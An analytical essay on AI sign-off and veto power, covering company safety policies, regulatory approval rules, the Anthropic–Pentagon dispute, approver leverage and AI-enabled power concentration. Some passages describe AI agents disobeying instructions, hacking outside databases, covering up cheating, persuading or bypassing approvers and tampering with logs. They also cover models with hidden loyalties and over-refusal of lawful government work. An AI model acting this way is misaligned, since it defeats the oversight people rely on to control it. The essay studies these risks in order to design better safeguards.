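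| Embedded outside evaluators | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Does not arise |
| White House accord | Nobody expressly | Nothing automatically | Nobody | Does not arise |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Either of two trained people | Action on one biometric match | The user of the system | Possibly a third checker |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Any of three senior officials | Development or fielding of a weapon | The service that wants it | The deputy secretary of defence, in urgent cases |

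### Anthropic's policy and its changing promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had voluntary rules for catastrophic risks since September 2023. The current version, 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The company still works under it. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a change to its safety goals on 19 October.

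Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a report on the risks of its models and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release may go ahead. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, and the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs.

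The board and the Trust can each refuse sign-off in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own are creating high risks across the industry, but argue that its models add little to them. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must explicitly approve the risk report. Either can withhold its consent, which makes this the policy's nearest equivalent to the EU's unanimity rule.

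But they approve a periodic report rather than each model. Anthropic can release a model between reports with only the officer's approval, although it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. It can also start using a powerful model internally and explain the decision in the next report, when a refusal could no longer prevent the first months of use.

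The policy used to contain a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026 with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two cases:

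- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have good safety measures. It will then wait until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that a developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace. A refusal inside one company stops only that company's model. If rivals release something similar, they in effect bypass the refusal, and the danger that worried the approver may arrive anyway. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the change abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, according to the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by thezvi. In April, after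 readers asked about the new text, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That preserves the right to refuse, but an approver under commercial pressure can no longer point to a rule that requires him to refuse.

Anthropic can also change the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them. The company issued five versions of the rules between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. But in July the company reduced the group that must see the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

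### OpenAI's committee and the model it held back

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee of directors, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 the company announced that the committee could delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that keep the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The commitments also let the committee order extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

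The commitments protect the committee's authority better than a policy that a company can rewrite by itself. They also slightly separate the people who can refuse sign-off from the people who lose money by waiting. Kolter sat only on the foundation's board, but most of his fellow directors served on the boards of both the foundation and the business when the reorganisation took effect.

OpenAI's best-known refusal came in September 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is unclear whether the committee or the executives made the decision, so the episode doesn't show whether the committee could block a release that the executives wanted.

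OpenAI's decision does show that a company will sometimes refuse to approve its own product, even when that means giving up, or at least postponing, income. OpenAI could resolve the objection by making the model behave better. Because it was both seeking approval and withholding it, it couldn't demand anything from outsiders in return for its consent.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to carry out its own promise with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

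Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what its own risk assessors use. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

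Only METR has this much access. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier receive less information but can publish freely. Those on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's sign-off to publish, when one might expect Anthropic to need theirs. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that researchers had worried such restrictions gave AI companies too much influence over outside reviews.

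Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a good one for access, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can only report a problem, and the company has no duty to wait for its report before releasing a model.

METR can still be useful as a safeguard. An embedded evaluator may notice something the executives have missed or would rather not publish, and a critical report gives the board, the Trust or a regulator grounds to act. But METR can't bargain with its consent, because nobody needs that consent. It could apply pressure only through what it chooses to publish, and Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it for money.

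### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make the same check. An independent board committee will receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

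The quoted text does not explicitly give anyone the power to stop a model. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether the model is safe to release, and weak controls can operate as intended. The board committee could probably go further if the rest of the board let it, since making sure that a company fixes a problem may mean holding a model back until the problem is fixed.

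The accord also leaves each company a good deal of choice. It creates no common auditor or single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. It adds no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law later might make sense.

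### Two rules that do require approval

The EU's AI Act contains one of the clearest examples of a personal sign-off. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the check disproportionate, even though mistakes by these authorities can lead to someone being detained.

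The check is law but does not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for this kind of high-risk system until 2 December 2027.

Either checker can refuse, but a refusal stops action on only one match. That gives the checker very little to bargain with, because one match is seldom worth much to the employer and the article does not forbid asking a third person. The checkers are more likely to agree too easily than to use a refusal as leverage, since they work for the organisation that wants to act.

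The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. A second review is required before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt.

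Any of the three officials can therefore stop a weapon, and the armed service that wants it has to wait. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need, but not the accompanying legal review. This is closer to a Senate hold than an EU veto, because one official can slow a project but a superior can let it proceed. The directive is the department's own rule, so a secretary can rewrite it without Congress. It is unclear whether the 2023 text still stands unchanged. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the results of these reviews, so it is hard to tell whether any official has ever refused to sign off.

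### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had about as much formal power over an AI company as any body has held. It controlled the business, and no investor could overrule it. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and the board's chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

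Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained.

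Nobody had found a legal way round OpenAI's board, but the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the board in control of a company with hardly any staff. In terms of the price formula, their threat made the board easy to bypass within a weekend. A body that can stop a company still depends on the people who work there, and OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned sale of their shares was in doubt.

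The board also gave no examples of what Altman had concealed, so employees and investors had little reason to support it. Senator Tillis, by contrast, said from the start why he was refusing to advance Fed nominees and what would satisfy him.

A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The episode therefore only loosely fits the common account of a safety board losing to commercial interests. The review also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but in haste and without hearing Altman's side. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's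 safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the board could not have refused that release.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic was negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to remove two limits, on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

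The Pentagon answered that it must be free to use the tools it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not decide how it operates. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. He told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

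Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes. The two courts have reached opposite results.

- **California.** Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. The statute before her concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found that the government had instead retaliated against the company for its public criticism.
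- **Washington.** On 25 September the federal appeals court there upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The second statute covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology, whether or not they mean harm. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a security risk.

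The appeals court relied on more than deference to the military. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the court's reasoning, notes that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Commanders could not be sure that the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The dissenting judge thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

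The courts also disagree about motive. Lin relied on public remarks by Trump and Hegseth, and on an internal memo that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*, she also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating for Anthropic's next model after labeling the company a threat. The appeals majority thought the government had excluded Anthropic because it refused the contract terms. Both motives may have been present, but the difference matters a lot to the company because it can stay silent more easily than it can give up its limits.

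The dispute was unresolved in late November 2026. In late September Lin's order was still in effect, so Anthropic had won under one statute and lost under the other. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

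Anthropic's refusal concerned what the military would do with Claude, and the company asked for nothing else in return. The Pentagon could get around the refusal by buying from another supplier, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to do so, but switching would have taken time. In March Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems, The Week reported, and the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran.

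So the government tried to make refusing more expensive by cutting Anthropic off from federal customers and, through the order to contractors, from companies whose dealings with it had nothing to do with defence. This was linkage by the side that wanted the approval. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. Seventeen former national security officials urged the appeals court to reconsider, warning that developers will stop setting safeguards if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can bring such a label (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

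The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits still deserves an answer, because nobody elected the company, and a supplier whose product is already inside military systems could use its consent to bargain over many other matters. Anthropic's limits are easier to defend because they were narrow and stated in advance, but another company might set broader limits or change them in the middle of a war.

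### Has anyone traded AI approval for a favour?

No AI approver is publicly known to have given consent in return for an unrelated concession. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because formal sign-off over AI is only a few years old, companies rarely publish internal refusals, and a private trade would leave as little trace as most Senate holds did before 2007. Most approvers are also employees or directors of the company that wants the approval, and an employee who demanded a favour for signing could lose his job.

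In both public disputes, the pressure fell on the party that had refused. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and Anthropic kept its two limits but lost government business.

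## Which lessons carry over to AI sign-off?

There is no public case of an AI approver trading consent for a favour, so these lessons are inferred from how senators and governments have behaved. The most direct lesson is that nobody will concede more to a blocker than they would lose by managing without him. When he is delaying a group of AI systems, somebody can often calculate that loss by the hour.

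### What ten hours of waiting are worth

A hypothetical company has 1,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, each producing $20 of value an hour. The agents reach a step that needs one person's approval. She refuses, and nobody else can decide for ten hours. The stop costs the company 1,000 × $20 × 10, or $200,000.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate the price formula given earlier. Suppose the approver would accept any payment (r = 0), the company expects no later trouble from paying her (F = 0), and the two sides split the gain equally (α = 0.5). If the company has no way to proceed without her, the price of her consent is $100,000. If a second person can take over the decision after one hour, the company loses only $20,000 by waiting for him, and the price drops to $10,000. She keeps the same right to refuse but loses nine-tenths of her leverage because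 the company no longer has to wait as long.

| Situation | Most the company would pay (C) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, ten-hour stop | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Substitute available after one hour | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Substitute after one hour, but paying would bring one more demand costing $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| No substitute, but 900 of the agents have other work | $20,000 | $10,000 |
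| Substitute after one hour, and 900 agents have other work | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Giving the idle agents other work can help as much as appointing a substitute. Senate leaders do something similar when they set aside a disputed nominee and take up business that nobody opposes.

The approver's leverage also shrinks as the stop goes on. After five hours the company has already lost $100,000, so paying her would save only the other $100,000, and the price has fallen to $50,000. Tuberville's position was different because his list kept growing. An AI approver would be in his position if new work piled up behind her refusal, or if a deadline made the last hours more expensive for the company than the first.

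She might ask for something other than money, such as another member of staff, a say in a colleague's project, or the end of a company policy she dislikes.

Losing $20,000 an hour also puts pressure on an approver who has found a real problem. Her managers can see the loss on a screen, while the harm she fears may never happen. A substitute therefore helps the honest approver too, because she can refuse without the company losing a day's work.

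### How an approver differs from a senator

Approvers in AI companies and members of legislatures are in different positions, and the differences pull the price in both directions.

| Difference | Effect on the approver's leverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer can dismiss her | Lowers it | Refusing may cost her the job, so she settles for less |
| She has no voters to impress | Lowers it | Holding out brings no reward of its own |
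| She may know only what AI systems report to her | Lowers it | She can't tell when to refuse or what her consent is worth |
| The AI system may persuade her or go ahead anyway | Lowers it | The system can get round her cheaply |
| The person losing by the delay can often grant her demand | Raises it | The pressure falls on someone able to pay |
| The company can pay her privately | Raises it | Other approvers may never learn that blocking pays |
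| Requests come daily or hourly | Raises it | She has many chances to ask for something |
| Few people may be qualified to decide | Raises it | The company takes longer to find a substitute |

The threat of dismissal matters most when the approver is an employee. Tuberville's colleagues could complain about him and outvote him, but expelling a senator takes a two-thirds vote. The other EU governments can suspend Hungary's vote only if all 26 agree that it has seriously breached EU values. A company can dismiss an employee in an afternoon, and that threat lowers r, perhaps below zero, in which case she signs without any payment.

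The threat works just as well against an approver who is right. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect decision-makers at every level to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and expect those who resist to be replaced by those who don't. A company can soon bring this about without dismissing many people if it promotes approvers who sign quickly and moves the others to different work.

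Employees can also leave. Jacob Coxon worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, then resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. His departure led Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, to ask who can require a pause, and why the answer should depend mainly on the firms that gain by moving first. Resigning draws attention to a danger but does not stop any model. The person who resigns also gives up whatever influence he had inside, whereas a senator can protest for ten months and keep his seat.

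Sign-off over AI systems also differs in the information available to the person deciding. A senator who doubts a nominee can read the file, call former colleagues and ask staff to investigate. Someone approving the work of a thousand fast agents mostly has to rely on summaries, which other AI systems may write. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, expects more broadly that if AI makes fraud subtler and faster, auditors may increasingly need AI to keep up.

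*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses an invented scenario to show how this could make a veto meaningless. The US government puts AI development under a nine-member oversight council. One company, Apex, holds three of the seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse if he blocks it, and he drops the idea. Later, Apex's systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what information reaches the other members.

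In this story, nobody overrules the president or the rest of the council, who keep their power to refuse but rarely find a reason to use it. The story shows that whoever supplies an approver's information can gain leverage the approver has lost, though as fiction it is no evidence that this is likely. The supplier could hide a real danger in its own project or, just as easily, produce a false alarm to stop a rival's.

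The officers on Tuberville's list couldn't bargain with him, and most could only wait. An AI system awaiting approval may be able to argue its own case well. Anthropic recognises this risk in the document that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also wants Claude to become more suspicious when someone offers a persuasive case for crossing one of its absolute limits.

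Human approvers could borrow that second idea. When the best argument for an exception comes from the system that would benefit, the approver could ask someone who hasn't talked to the system to check the argument. This will sometimes delay a request that deserved approval.

An AI system may also act without permission. Breakthrough Journal's sceptical *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that the agents in the Hugging Face incident of 2026 acted of their own volition, but accepts that they violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. For sign-off, why the agents went ahead matters less than that they did. When senators prepared to go round Tuberville, they proposed a resolution in public and needed nine Republican votes to pass it. But if an agent goes round its approver, nobody accountable has chosen to do so, and people may not find out for some time.

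An approver inside a company has some advantages over Tuberville. The officers he held up had nothing to offer him, whereas a manager losing $20,000 an hour may control budgets, hiring and promotions, much as the governments in the package deal of December 2022 controlled some of Hungary's money. The Pentagon also had reason to fear that a concession to Tuberville would encourage the other 99 senators, but a manager can do an approver a favour privately, without encouraging other approvers to block.

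For employees, the fear of losing their jobs probably outweighs all this. If so, companies should worry more about approvers who agree too easily than about those who demand favours. But approvers whom the company can't dismiss, such as a regulator, a government department or an independent board, would have something closer to a senator's leverage, especially if the law gave them a firm right to refuse and no one else could decide in their place.

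### When only a few people have to agree

Writers on AI and concentrated power worry more about a world in which nobody's agreement is needed than about approvers who ask for too much. Several works from 2025 and 2026 explore this worry by considering an AI-enabled coup. Coups have usually needed many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with AI that companies use internally, argues that highly advanced systems could let a small group carry one out. It adds that AI companies may gain abilities normally associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have.

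The same argument applies to ordinary undertakings. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce could skip that step.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) turns this into an objection to racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The usual argument for racing is that the winning state would gain a decisive military advantage over other states. The company, project leader or security agency controlling the system would then have a similar advantage over everyone else at home. The paper compares such a system to a soldier who should refuse illegal orders, and concludes that the system would need moral or constitutional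 principles that override its operators' instructions.

Anthropic argues that AI could remove the check that refusal places on illegitimate seizures of power. People attempting to seize power this way have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. AI could do the work of the people who might have refused.

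The check on an illegitimate order could weaken quickly as the order comes to depend on fewer people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the order can't succeed unless everyone it depends on cooperates, and each person has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is more than 99% if the order depends on 100 people, 23% if it depends on five, and 5% if it depends on one. The last person whose consent is still necessary may be the only human able to stop the order, and will probably go along with it.

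One soldier's refusal has usually not been decisive, because most orders don't need every soldier. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the other forces not to intervene. One person's refusal works only where nobody can replace them in time. Law and design determine where that is the case, so a government or company could deliberately preserve such positions for its most dangerous decisions.

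Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. It asks Claude to judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping anyone seize "unprecedented and illegitimate" control is among the few things Claude must never do.

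These absolute limits apply to Claude's own actions. They require Claude to refuse to take part in the harm, but not to prevent it by other means. Anthropic accepts that this will look wrong in some cases because it wants the behaviour to be predictable. The limits are a useful model for the question of leverage. A system that only declines a task is making a germane refusal, because it objects to the task itself. It would be using its refusal as leverage, as Tuberville did, if it withheld its work until somebody changed an unrelated policy.

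Relying on AI refusals has at least two problems. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake together, whereas soldiers make up their minds more or less separately. The people who control the model's training can also change every copy at once, so its refusals are only as independent as they are. 80,000 Hours describes military systems trained to obey one official rather than the law, and systems with hidden loyalties that outsiders would find hard to detect.

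AI refusals also cause problems for honest users. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused government work. An army has good reason to want equipment that performs lawful tasks every time. The dispute is about who decides what is lawful, and a model's refusal can't settle that.

Estimates of the danger are very rough. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so the reasoning behind it is more useful than the figure.

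Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, because their own government could notice the danger and step in. The government is then an outside approver that the company can't dismiss. But one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. In that case the two bodies most able to refuse each other are on the same side, so someone else would have to refuse.

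Researchers disagree about how power might become dangerously concentrated. According to *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, some worry mainly about the head of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state. Still others think economic forces could concentrate power without anybody seeking it. This disagreement affects who should hold a right of refusal, because an official whom the president can dismiss offers some protection against a company but very little against the president.

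Kulveit and colleagues are among those who worry about economic forces. In their account, states and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI replaces them, that reason weakens even if no one plans a coup. Their argument suggests that AI may take away the power to refuse that comes from being useful, such as that of a skilled worker who is hard to replace. People who can refuse because a rule gives them the right, as the EU treaties do for Hungary, keep that power however little they contribute, so an approver who wants to remain a check should prefer to have the right by rule.

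80,000 Hours itself gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Many companies might build equally good models, competition might put strong AI in ordinary people's hands, and AI might make direct democracy easier. It also considers whether concentrated power could reduce some other dangers of AI, and whether badly designed efforts to prevent concentration could backfire. Giving a few people a veto over every powerful system could backfire because those people would hold a great deal of power.

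*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might do best by insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control of weapons. They wouldn't have to trust those humans, only think them less dangerous than systems that pursue military objectives without compassion. The paper leaves open whether AI systems controlling dangerous weapons can allow for human disobedience. It also predicts pressure to use AI, since a government that declines to use superior AI may look irresponsible.

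### Substitute approvers

A good design would let members refuse easily for honest reasons while making it hard to trade a refusal for concessions. The 2023 disputes give some indication of which measures would do that.

Others could have bypassed both blockers wherever there was a way to act without their consent. The Senate majority could in effect do so with Tuberville, but only slowly, and the threat of a rule to speed this up ended most of his hold. The other EU governments could have used their national budgets to provide the €50 billion for Ukraine without Hungary's vote. They had no way to open membership talks without Hungary's consent, and that is the decision on which Hungary is still suspected of having been bought off.

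The weakness is that a manager who wants approval can keep asking until one approver agrees. Suppose each approver judges independently, refusing nine in ten dangerous requests and approving nine in ten sound ones.

| Arrangement | Chance that a dangerous request gets through | Chance that an approver seeking a favour can stop a sound request |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 100% |
| Either of two can approve | 19% | 10% |
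| Any of five can approve | 41% | 0.01% |
| One approver, whom two others can override if they both agree | 11% | 19% |

Letting any one of five people approve a request almost eliminates leverage, but it lets four times as many dangerous requests through. Letting two others together override a refusal keeps nearly all the protection, and an opportunist can then stop a sound request only about one time in five. These figures are invented, but the ranking of the rules holds for any reasonably careful approvers who judge separately. If they all read the same AI-written summary, a misleading one could fool them all, and adding approvers would help little.

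For a few decisions, such as giving an AI system control of weapons or changing whom it obeys, it may be better to have no substitute for a required sign-off. Someone who refuses could then demand very large concessions, and the people who need the approval would have to accept that risk. They can reduce it by asking early, since a refusal gives much less leverage weeks before a deadline than on the day.

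### Approval item by item

Tuberville's hold was powerful because it forced the Senate to handle hundreds of officers separately. AI approval could have the same problem. If each of the 1,000 agents needs permission once an hour and each request takes a minute to read, the company needs about 17 people reading continuously, and it would soon be tempted to drop the check. A better rule is to approve requests in groups and let the approver remove individual items. In May 2026, Senate leaders left a handful of disputed names off the list, and the Senate confirmed everyone else. If the approver in the example stops only the ten agents that worry her, a ten-hour stop costs $2,000 instead of $200,000, and the price of her consent falls from $100,000 to $1,000.

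Separating requests is also risky, because a harmful project can consist of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic warns Claude about users who split up harmful tasks this way. Somebody therefore has to review the whole plan as well as its parts, and that person's refusal will stop more than a refusal of any single part.

The EU's experience also suggests spacing decisions apart in time. The ambassadors could trade safely in December 2022 because they settled everything at one meeting. A company that doesn't want its approvers to trade should avoid deciding on a release and on the approver's budget in the same week.

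### Written reasons and a ban on unrelated demands

Requiring written reasons would not have stopped Tuberville, who explained his hold at length on the Senate floor. It might have exposed Hungary's shifting position on the arms refunds if Hungary had been required to write down at the start what would end its veto.

For AI systems, a reason of that kind also gives engineers something to fix, as OpenAI's reported objection to GPT-6.1 Astra did. A company should ask for reasons for approvals too, because otherwise refusing takes more work than agreeing, and busy people will agree. It should also check whether an AI system wrote the reasons, since a fluent explanation produced in seconds shows very little about what the approver noticed.

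A ban on unrelated demands would have covered Tuberville's hold, because his condition had nothing to do with whether any officer deserved promotion. But only the senators themselves could have enforced it. Hungary would have denied that its demands were unrelated, though Orbán's advisers at times openly said they were.

Companies are better placed to enforce a ban, because they can write it into an employment contract and dismiss anyone who breaks it. But managers could also use the ban against valid safety objections. Suppose an approver refuses to release a model until the company restores a safety team it has just cut. A manager could call the demand unrelated because the team is not part of the model. The test suggested earlier, whether the approval itself would cause or reward the harm, would probably allow the approver's demand if the team's absence made the release less safe. Someone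 other than the manager who wants the release should apply that test, or the ban will mostly silence awkward approvers.

### Budgets and recorded overrides

The EU has a partial precedent for keeping approvers away from money they could bargain over. In December 2023, the governments that wanted Hungary's vote on Ukraine had no say over the €10.2 billion, which only the Commission could release. This may not have prevented an unspoken deal, but it made an open one much harder than it had been a year earlier.

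An approver in an AI company shouldn't be able to ask the team she is reviewing for staff, computing power or a bonus, and the team shouldn't decide her pay, her promotion or whether she keeps her job. The second restriction probably matters more, because an employer can easily replace an employee. Anthropic's rule that its outside evaluators must be financially independent follows the same logic.

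A recorded override lets a named senior person proceed despite an approver's refusal, if he writes down his decision and his reasons. The Senate had something similar in 2023, when the majority confirmed General Brown over Tuberville's objection with every senator's vote on the record. A recorded override takes away nearly all of the approver's leverage, since the company can always go ahead. Her refusal still has some force, because the person who overrides her takes the blame if she turns out to be right.

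This suits ordinary commercial decisions better than the cases that writers on coups worry about. Somebody giving an illegitimate order would sign an override if he expected to control whoever read it later. The record helps only if it goes at once to people he can't dismiss, such as an independent board, a court or a regulator. It also has to be kept where the AI systems it describes can't alter it, because agents that cover up cheating could also tamper with a log.

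### Time limits

A deadline makes delay finite, but everything depends on what happens when it passes.

A rule that turns silence or an unresolved refusal into approval removes the blocker's leverage, but also their power to protect anyone. Under such a rule, the officers Tuberville held up would have been confirmed on schedule, but so would any nominee whose opponents needed a few more weeks to find evidence. The rule is worse for AI sign-off, because AI agents can produce requests faster than people can read them. If 1,000 agents each send one request an hour and an approver needs five minutes for each, she can read 12 an hour, and the other 988 are approved unread.

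If an expired request for sign-off counts as refused, the check stays in place, but the blocker also keeps its leverage because it only has to wait. EU sanctions had to be renewed regularly, which gave Hungary this kind of leverage over what happened to Russia's frozen reserves until the other governments found a legal basis that did not require renewal.

A deadline can also pass the decision to other people. In the example, the approver has an hour, after which the request goes to two others, who can approve it only if they both agree. Refusing gives her little leverage, since they will soon take over. An applicant gains nothing by flooding her with requests so that some expire unread, because those still need both of the others to approve them. For decisions too dangerous to pass on in this way, expiry should count as refusal, even though that leaves the approver with some leverage.
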